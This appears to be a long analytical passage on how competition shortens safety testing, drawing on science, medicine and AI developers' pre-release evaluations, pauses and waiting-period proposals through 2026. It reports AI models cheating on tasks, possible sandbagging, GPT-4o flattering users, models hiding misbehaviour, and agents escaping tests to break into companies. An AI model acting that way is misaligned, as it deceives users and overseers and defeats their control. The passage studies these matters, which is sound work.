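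Competition cut the planned time by a third but left most of the planned checks in place. Respondents might save some of that time by working harder or putting other projects aside, which would be a benefit of competition. They may also have exaggerated how careful they would be, and only about a tenth of those invited answered. Scientists in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers to the same questions.

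For a self-trial, the reduction in time is more worrying than the reduction in checks, because of late faults.

### Repairing rushed work

Other researchers later improved many of the rushed structures. The best later versions closed about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But an improved structure usually needs new crystals and new measurements, and the best version appeared on average four years after the original. At $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. The upper figure counts every repeated structure, but well under half of those improved the quality, so the lower figure is more believable.

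A digital agent may not get a second chance like this, since a bad modification can remove its wish to undo the change.

Structural biologists once had an informal agreement that reduced competitive pressure. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually left the structure to that team. The rule broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. A similar rule among agents would give them time to test the promising modifications they found, but it would probably break down too once there were many competitors.

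### What losing a race costs

How much it makes sense for a team to rush depends on how much it would lose by coming second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races in the same archive in which the second team had submitted its structure before the winner's became public. The losing teams had already finished, so they had little chance to change their work in response. It was hard to predict the winner from the teams' experience or reputation.

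The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They still received 44% of the citations that the two papers earned together, which is far from winner-take-all. Researchers expected much worse:

| | Researchers' estimate | All projects in the archive | Races most like the survey's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
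| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The expected loss is the chance of losing a race multiplied by the share of citations lost. It is about 16% on the researchers' estimates, but the real figure is about 0.6% for all projects and 1.1% for the races most like the one in the survey. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school magazine, that scientists think losing a race is catastrophic when it probably isn't.

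The fear is somewhat less exaggerated than these figures suggest. The chance of losing is low partly because teams already hurry, and a team that slowed down alone would lose more often. The 3% also leaves out teams that lost at an earlier stage. Losing can damage a career as well as a paper. Scientists who lost a race received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and newcomers 34% fewer.

A smaller penalty for losing would justify much longer tests. The stopping rule was based on the assumption that an agent gets nothing once its rival overtakes it. Suppose instead that the agent keeps to its schedule, adopts the modification, and still gets 79% of the value. It should then test for 106 days against the 50-day rival instead of 39. If it wrongly believed that it would keep only 41%, as the biologists' estimates suggest, it would stop after 71 days. Markets for AI may reward the winner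 more than science does, but an agent that overestimates the penalty will test too little in either case.

Teams that learned partway through their work that they had lost often used the extra time well. They spent 1.4 years longer on their projects than teams that lost at the last stage, and more of them used a technique that builds on an existing structure. They also tended to study more proteins and look further into what the proteins do. An agent that has lost a race to adopt a modification could likewise learn from the winner's experience before adopting it.

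### Trials that use up the patent

Expensive trial time can also prevent a modification from being tried at all. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) studied this in cancer drugs. A company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, so a trial takes longer when the patients have longer to live. The paper compares two prostate cancer trials. A company paid for a three-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients whose cancer had not.

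An American patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies typically apply for it when they discover the drug. Each year of testing therefore leaves one year less to sell the drug without competition from copies. Companies may also care too little about distant profits. Budish and colleagues could not tell how much each of these reasons contributes. They studied the cost of waiting rather than races between companies, and did not measure how many rivals a company had.

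One study matched cancer trials registered between 1973 and 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, each with one type of cancer at one stage. Nearly 12,000 trials were for cancers that had spread, which about 10% of patients survive for five years, and about 6,000 were for cancers that had not, which about 70% survive. Only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Across the groups, each increase of 10 percentage points in five-year survival was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients did not weaken the pattern.

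Blood cancers help test whether early cancers attract less research because progress against them is harder or because patients want new drugs less urgently. Regulators accept changes in blood and bone marrow as evidence that a drug for blood cancer works, and these changes appear long before differences in survival. Among blood cancers, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers. But the deadliest blood cancers, for which the quicker measure saves little time, had about as many trials as other equally deadly cancers, so blood cancers don't seem to be easier to study in general.

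Even an investor willing to wait would prefer a quicker trial, so Budish and colleagues also compared private funding with public. For each 10-point rise in survival, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6%, and the number of privately funded trials fell by about 4.4 percentage points more. Of roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known funder, essentially all were publicly funded. All six drugs that regulators had approved for preventing cancer relied on either quicker measures or public money. The registry lists the funder for only about half of the trials, which could distort the private share, though probably not how that share changes with survival.

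Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost 890,000 years of life because trials for most cancers could not be as quick as those for blood cancers. They value these years at $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. Both estimates cover the full benefit of quicker trials, and correcting companies' preference for short projects is only part of that benefit.

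In a self-trial, the modification's working life would correspond to the patent's term. If a better version will replace the modification after 90 days, a 60-day trial uses up two thirds of the time in which it could be useful. An agent under pressure would then favour modifications it can judge in a day, such as a faster search routine, over changes to how it learns or what it values. Unlike short-horizon bias, this pressure keeps modifications that take longer to judge from being tried at all, so a record of completed trials would not reveal their absence.

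A quick substitute for a long trial could help if it predicts the later result. PSA is a protein that rises with prostate cancer, but lowering it does not necessarily help patients live longer. Blood pressure and cholesterol have worked much better as substitutes in heart disease trials. Researchers identified both as major risks in the federally funded Framingham Heart Study, which followed people for decades. Once regulators accepted these measures, companies could test many heart drugs without waiting for heart attacks or deaths.

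Agents could do something similar by running a few forks for a very long time and looking for early signs of faults that appear late. Any agent could then use those signs, so rivals would have a reason to share the work of running the forks. But a new modification might break the link between the early sign and the fault, much as a drug can lower PSA without extending life.

### Bacteria that copy less carefully

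Competition can also change how accurately a lineage copies itself, without anyone deciding to change it. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical ancestors. Each day his laboratory moves a hundredth of each population into fresh food, where the bacteria compete to multiply. Sniegowski, Gerrish and Lenski reported in *Evolution of High Mutation Rates in Experimental Populations of E. coli* (1997) that three of the twelve populations had evolved high mutation rates within 10,000 generations. Six had done so by 50,000 generations, according to *Tempo and Mode of Genome Evolution in a 50,000-Generation Experiment* (Tenaillon, Barrick and colleagues, 2016).

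These bacteria had defects in the genes that prevent or repair copying errors. Most mutations with any effect are harmful, so the defects gave them no direct advantage. But a lineage that makes more errors acquires beneficial mutations sooner. The *E. coli* in this experiment reproduced only by dividing, so a beneficial mutation was inherited along with the defect that produced it, and both spread.

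One population later evolved to copy its DNA more accurately. *Mutation Rate Dynamics in a Bacterial Population Reflect Tension Between Adaptation and Genetic Load* (Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a defect had raised the mutation rate about 150-fold. Two branches of the population then independently acquired mutations that cut the rate by 40% to 60%, leaving it at 60 to 90 times the original. By then the bacteria had acquired many of the larger improvements, so further errors brought less benefit and the harmful ones mattered more.

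Lower copying accuracy resembles adopting untested changes because both let a lineage try more changes but also expose it to more harmful ones. If agents multiply by copying the most successful agent whole, they will also copy its habit of skipping tests, whether or not that habit helped. Agents could avoid this by copying only the useful modification, which Lenski's bacteria cannot do.

The analogy also fails in other ways. A bacterium with a repair defect doesn't save testing time, and it can't inspect a mutation before passing it on. The population can also lose millions of cells to bad mutations without much harm, whereas a single agent that modifies itself directly may lose everything. Half of the populations kept roughly their original mutation rate for 50,000 generations, so even strong competition doesn't always favour weaker checking.

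### Faster repairs

Competition can improve quality when customers notice the difference. In *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman, Nandkumar and Telang (2010) compared security flaws shared by different numbers of software companies to estimate how rivals affect how soon a company releases a repair. Companies repaired a flaw faster when more of their direct rivals shared it. They were also faster when it affected more companies in other markets, so part of the pressure came from something other than competition for customers.

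This is good evidence that rivalry can speed up repairs, but weaker evidence that it improves testing. The study measured how quickly companies responded to a known flaw, not how hard they looked for flaws before selling the software, and a company can release a repair sooner by testing it less. Rivalry might similarly make an agent quick to remove a modification once its customers notice a fault. The protein study is closer to a self-trial, because there the extra care came before release and delayed the reward.

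## How long AI developers have tested before release

Hill and Stein could measure haste in protein research because an archive records the date of each step in a team's work. AI has no such archive, so most of what outsiders know about testing times comes from anonymous sources in news stories, or from dates that developers and outside evaluators choose to publish. Developers' tests differ from a self-trial because the developer, not the model, decides what to do with the results. But a developer that could test for another week while its rivals release their models is in much the same position as the agent in the stopping rule.

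### Days where there had been months

Eight people, including staff and outside testers, told the Financial Times that they now had days for work that had once taken months (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, 11 April 2025). GPT-4, released in March 2023, had six months of testing, while testers of o3, then OpenAI's next big model, had days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the sources attributed the shorter tests to OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the haste "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

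These people knew how long they had worked, but they could only infer why. They may not have been typical. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 (a developer's report on a new model's tests and risks), METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, had 15 days for its work. METR counted "only three weeks". So at least one outside group had weeks to test o3, though it worked on earlier versions of the model.

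Windows Central reports, citing one unnamed source, that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A one-week test would probably have missed them, but the capabilities were present from the first day, so more testers or quicker methods might have found them sooner.

Windows Central also cites a 2024 report that OpenAI had rushed the launch of GPT-4o, an earlier model. A source said that staff received invitations to the launch party before the safety team had run its tests. Yet outside testers had started working with versions of GPT-4o in early March, about two and a half months before its release in May, and continued until late June. Both accounts could be true if outsiders tested unfinished versions for months while the safety team had little time with the final one.

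### Telling efficiency from cutting short

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. Four days after the newspaper's story, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. It said experts would still examine models in depth to make sure the automated tests measured the right things.

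Automation can save time, since a computer can put thousands of prompts to many copies of a model at once, while a person typing them would need weeks. But it doesn't explain why a developer would leave out a test. To see what a determined criminal could get from a model, a tester must first train it further on dangerous material. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models, and The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini gives such a result only for GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that no standard required these tests, that it followed best practice, and that it described its methods openly.

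The newspaper's sources also objected that testers often receive a checkpoint, a version saved before training is complete. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. That may be true of most checkpoints, but a self-modifying agent should adopt the exact variant it tested, because even a small edit could matter.

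OpenAI could settle much of the argument by running its automated tests on the original GPT-4. If they found in a few days what took people two months to find, the time saving would be real. It could also publish how many attempts and hours of expert work each model received, along with the faults users found after release. If testing time fell and users found no more faults than before, that would suggest testing had become more efficient. Continued reports from testers of experiments they had no time to run would suggest the tests were being cut short.

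### The update that flattered users

Two weeks after the Financial Times story, OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users, encourage their doubts and anger, and urge them to act on impulse. Because *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own review of what went wrong, it is the most direct evidence in this record about a decision to end testing and release an update.

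OpenAI tests many small changes to a model separately, combines the promising ones, and then tests the combination. One of the changes in this update rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. A self-modifying agent that tests its changes on separate forks would face the same problem, so it would have to test the combination as a new variant.

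OpenAI did test the combination, and it did well on fixed sets of questions. In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process included no test for flattery. It chose to follow the question and A/B test results rather than the testers' impressions.

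The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of the model changes over time (reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a post on the company's user forum). This is short-horizon bias, similar to what Google found with advertisements.

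A longer trial might not have helped much, though. The fault became obvious within two days of the full release, and some testers had sensed it earlier. OpenAI needed to measure the right thing and take the testers' doubts seriously. It doesn't mention rivals or a deadline in its review, so the episode is weak evidence about competition. It is much better evidence that developers can approve a harmful change because their trial measured the wrong thing.

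OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality even when the metrics were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. Only the volunteer trials clearly make testing longer, since the other changes mostly affect what OpenAI looks for and who can stop a launch.

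### What outside evaluators had time for

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, extends the record beyond April 2025 with access times published in system cards and evaluators' reports up to April 2026. The blogger used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and only spot-checked the results, so individual entries could be wrong. In the table, AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and SecureBio is an organisation that works on biological risks.

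| Model and release date | Tester | Time with the model | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Several groups | Six months | Unnamed sources |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2.5 months | Inferred from OpenAI's dates |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week | METR |
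| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | OpenAI, METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | A week at most | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI |

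Testing times had already fallen sharply before the Financial Times wrote about it, since METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024. After that, the times go up and down without a clear trend. The fall also looks steeper than it was, because the early figures cover a whole programme of tests, while most of the later ones cover the work of a single organisation. The list is also limited to what somebody chose to disclose. Google, for instance, has said only that outside groups had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in early 2024.

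Most of these periods are shorter than the European Union has since recommended. Under its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. Of the models released from September 2024 onwards, only GPT-5 comes close. METR first received a version of it on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release.

Some evaluators have said they didn't have enough time to do what they wanted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch, and had even less time for testing. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Faster automated tests would not have solved this, because nobody had yet designed the experiments. After its six days with o1-preview, METR also could not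 confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities, though lack of time may not have been the only reason.

### What fits into two weeks

The diary in METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, shows how little of a testing period can be spent on the final model. METR received an early version on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second version was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published on 19 November. Nearly all of its published results came after the bug warning. METR therefore had two days of reliable testing before its preliminary report and a week before publication.

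It still got a lot done. It checked 385 attempts at programming and research tasks for cheating and confirmed 14 cases.

METR tested much less for harmful behaviour, which was not the purpose of this evaluation. It put the model through three staged situations, ten times each, where it could commit blackmail, leak secrets or let a man die. The model never misbehaved, but 30 runs are only enough to rule out an average misbehaviour rate above about 10%. METR could have done the runs in parallel, so with more effort it could have done more of them in the same time.

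The quality of a test also depends on what the testers can see. METR had about three weeks to test each of o3 and GPT-5, but it considered the GPT-5 evaluation much better. OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's reasoning and answered a list of questions about the model's training. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of that reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, gave OpenAI credit for the extra access and said that this access and better methods had made the evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones.

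By June 2026, better access was no longer enough for METR to estimate a model's abilities reliably. METR (2026) could read the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, test a version with fewer restrictions, and learn about incidents inside OpenAI. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It doesn't state how long it had for testing, but another week of the same tests would probably not have resolved the differences between the estimates.

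METR was more worried about models that learn to hide their misbehaviour. It says traditional pre-release evaluations cannot check for this, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. In 2026 METR also carried out two longer risk assessments, from February to March and from August to October. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists these separately from METR's tests of single models.

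OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's posts on both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of this, but warns readers not to treat its evaluations as formal oversight.

### Governments as early testers

If every developer has to give a government the same period of early access, none of them falls behind the others by doing so. The United States moved partway towards this in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which officials could have a model up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The White House finished the framework by its deadline, Stanciuc reported in August (*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). The tests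 measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Thirty days is longer than most of the access times in the table, but officials may use only part of it, and a developer that feels pressed can decline to take part.

The American tests also interfered with British ones for a time. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US officials had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Kelly cited a Politico report, whose sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. On 22 September the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, apparently without the British tests. Some outside testing continued, as METR lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 from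 that day, done in partnership with Anthropic.

The administration reversed the request in October. This news is also second-hand, since The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) is a Reuters story about a Telegraph report. Neither company had commented. Two governments can test copies of one model at the same time, so making one wait for the other adds delay without improving either test. If the developer won't postpone its launch, the second government can't test the model before release.

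### What the policies allow when a rival moves first

Two leading developers' safety policies take their rivals' conduct into account. OpenAI's updated framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the change to its requirements publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

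Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. It makes OpenAI a little like the players in Han and colleagues' simulation who copy their opponent's last move. The conditions should prevent simple copying, but the third condition is easier to meet once a dangerous system is already on the market, because another adds less to the total risk. If several developers reasoned this way, each could find its own adjustment harmless while standards fell across all of them.

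In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In a statement that Firstpost quotes, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

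Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly argues that the danger depends on every developer. If careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Gan's model only partly supports this, because in it a company that slows down alone still achieves something. Anthropic's stronger claim, that a pause could leave the world less safe, depends on how much good the company does by staying ahead. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

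Anthropic (2026) gave another reason, more closely related to the length of tests. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This is a real case, reported by a developer, of the problem with the 60-day trial for a modification that will last only 90 days.

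Testing more often can make each test less thorough. Anthropic once required a full assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led its teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of more thorough ones.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all of its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. These promises resemble the behaviour of the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, who uses its lead to take more precautions. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, the most dangerous situation in the race models. Anthropic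 has since revised the policy and lists version 3.3 as taking effect on 26 May 2026.

Many critics concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some now consider developers' safety commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make some effort but nothing that would interfere much with its business. Critics also ask why anyone else would make such a commitment if Anthropic can't keep one. This objection seems stronger than the charge of bad faith, because a promise to pause is useful mainly because rivals and governments can rely on it when pausing becomes expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that point.

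### Release dates and motives

Anthropic's statements show that competition changed a policy, but not that it shortened any particular test. The best evidence that it did is still what the Financial Times' sources said about OpenAI, though OpenAI gave a different explanation. A testing window can also be short because a model differs only slightly from the last one. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement, and two weeks may be reasonable for that.

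Release dates are not enough to tell whether competition cuts tests short. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched models on 22 September 2026, which might reflect a race or a coincidence. Governments also influence releases. Lawfare reports that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Every leading AI developer has rivals, so there is no comparison group like Hill and Stein's consortia.

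The release date may also be the wrong point to measure from, because a developer's staff can use a model long before the public does. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI says that models inside the companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that published evaluations may not represent how people actually use the models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude models had broken into three companies during tests. Both companies had run the models without their usual safeguards. OpenAI paused training twice within three months. Longer tests under the same conditions would have given the models more time to break out, so an agent that lengthens its trials also needs stronger containment for its forks.

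## Pauses and waiting periods at AI developers in 2026

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, but later that year both it and OpenAI held back some of their most advanced work. The companies mostly wanted time to secure their systems, whereas an agent in a self-trial wants to observe a finished variant for longer. A waiting period, a fixed minimum time between finishing a new system and putting it to a given use, is closer to a self-trial, and by December Anthropic had promised a short one.

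### What the companies held back

In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened and tested its research environments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August, but smaller runs and evaluations continued. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the pause to a security incident in July and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

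OpenAI had launched Astra by early September, so the August pause did not keep it from customers for long. Later that month, after a series of security incidents, the company paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models. It disclosed this on 30 November and said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on a TechCrunch story. Stopping the tests along with the training made sense because July's incident had happened during an evaluation. A self-modifying agent would also have to stop both if its forks escaped during a trial.

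Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's aims match what its developers intend. The delay was not a response to an incident. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if needed.

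Anthropic's delay is better evidence than OpenAI's pause on whether competitors will give up time for caution, because Anthropic was trying to prevent problems it had not yet seen. OpenAI stopped after something had gone wrong, much as an agent might stop after finding a fault in a variant.

### What the delays cost

Neither company quantified its losses. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". For a company three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half of its lead.

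Delay can also bring benefits. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that shifting the company's focus to safety would have a cost but be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both benefit from a reputation for making sacrifices, so their descriptions of the cost should be treated with some caution. Anthropic disclosed its delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut.

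The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a computer model of how AI speeds up its own progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in this model, the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic may still sell its next model six weeks late, but its researchers kept working in the meantime, and later models can use what they found.

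OpenAI's experience with Astra gives some idea of what a developer loses if its staff can't use a new model. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding agent Codex, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" in the period before its general release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a post in which he says his team became so much more productive that it brought some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux has an obvious reason to praise the model, and the speedup he described applied to only some of the team's plans.

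In a more careful estimate, METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. At that rate, a company that gave up all AI assistance for 60 days would do about 35 days' worth of its usual work and lose about 25 days. Giving up only the newest model would slow it less, because its staff would still have the previous one.

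A developer that is short of processors may lose less by pausing its training, because it can use the freed processors to serve customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. The shortage came in the same month as OpenAI's second pause, so it might have made the decision to pause easier.

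### How a waiting period works

A company that relies on pauses has to decide each time whether the danger justifies the delay, usually while expecting a rival's next release. A waiting period fixes the length of the delay in advance.

Anthropic has promised that after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It can still use the model for other things during that time, such as safety research. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the promise, which Anthropic describes as an experiment.

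Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency that could lengthen it substantially. The wait would apply to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. He aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without any human taking part or understanding what is happening. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

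The most detailed version comes from annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. It would work as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints. For each one it sends an outside auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the exact weights.
2. The clock starts when the developer files the hash. Until the wait ends, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.
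3. Training continues in the meantime, because further training of the checkpoint's own weights does not count as using it.
4. When the wait is over, the developer's staff may use the checkpoint for ordinary work.

The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90 because more capable models have problems that are harder to find in a short test. These include problems involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents, where late faults are most likely.

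The fingerprint would also address OpenAI testers' complaint about unfinished checkpoints, because the tested and deployed weights have to be identical.

The rule also has an emergency exception. If a harmful model were already causing damage and the developer had just trained one that could counter it, the auditor could release that one checkpoint early, for that purpose only. A legislature or standards body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

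The proposal still allows further training during the wait. One reason it gives is that a ban would lead developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing, since each one would stop their work. Another is that better training methods would pile up unused, which could make the next model a bigger jump.

The AI Futures Project suggested the strictest rule, which is that AI research should use only AI systems that finished training at least nine months earlier. If a company finished a new model every three months, its researchers would be working with one that was three generations old.

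| Rule | Length of the wait | What the developer may not do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise | 14 days after training | Use the model to improve later models |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Use the model to improve later models |
| annawang's proposal | 10 days after filing, perhaps rising to 90 | Use the checkpoint internally except for safety tests |
| AI Futures Project's lag | Nine months after training | Use the model for any AI research |

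Under a voluntary promise, each company decides for itself which models are advanced enough to count. A law would need a measure that works across companies, which is hard to find. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, the measure of text prediction that So and colleagues used in their search, as a possible basis for capability thresholds. But 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some of the gains from reasoning step by step.

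A developer could also try to avoid a wait by improving its models in steps too small to trigger one. The proposal from annawang therefore compares each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so that small steps add up. It would penalise a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption.

### Why a 60-day wait costs 126 days

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

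The total delay is longer than one waiting period because every new model has to go through one. It is much shorter than the sum of all the waiting periods because research continues with the best model the company is already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the one being held.

A simplified calculation, made for this reference, shows how these two effects combine. Suppose that a new model would make research *g* times as fast as the previous one does, and that the company must wait *W* days before using it. In those *W* days the company does work that would have taken *W*/*g* days with the new model. Each wait therefore costs

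- *W* × (1 − 1/*g*) days

A 60-day wait sets research back by 30 days if the new model would double the speed of research, and by about five and a half days if it would increase that speed by 10%.

The next table applies this to a company whose research becomes eight times as fast overall, through either one large jump or several smaller ones. It assumes each wait ends before the next model is ready.

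| New models | Speed-up from each | Total delay with 60-day waits | Total delay with 14-day waits | Total if research stopped during 60-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 53 days | 12 days | 60 days |
| 3 | 2 times | 90 days | 21 days | 180 days |
| 6 | 1.41 times | 105 days | 25 days | 360 days |
| 12 | 1.19 times | 115 days | 27 days | 720 days |

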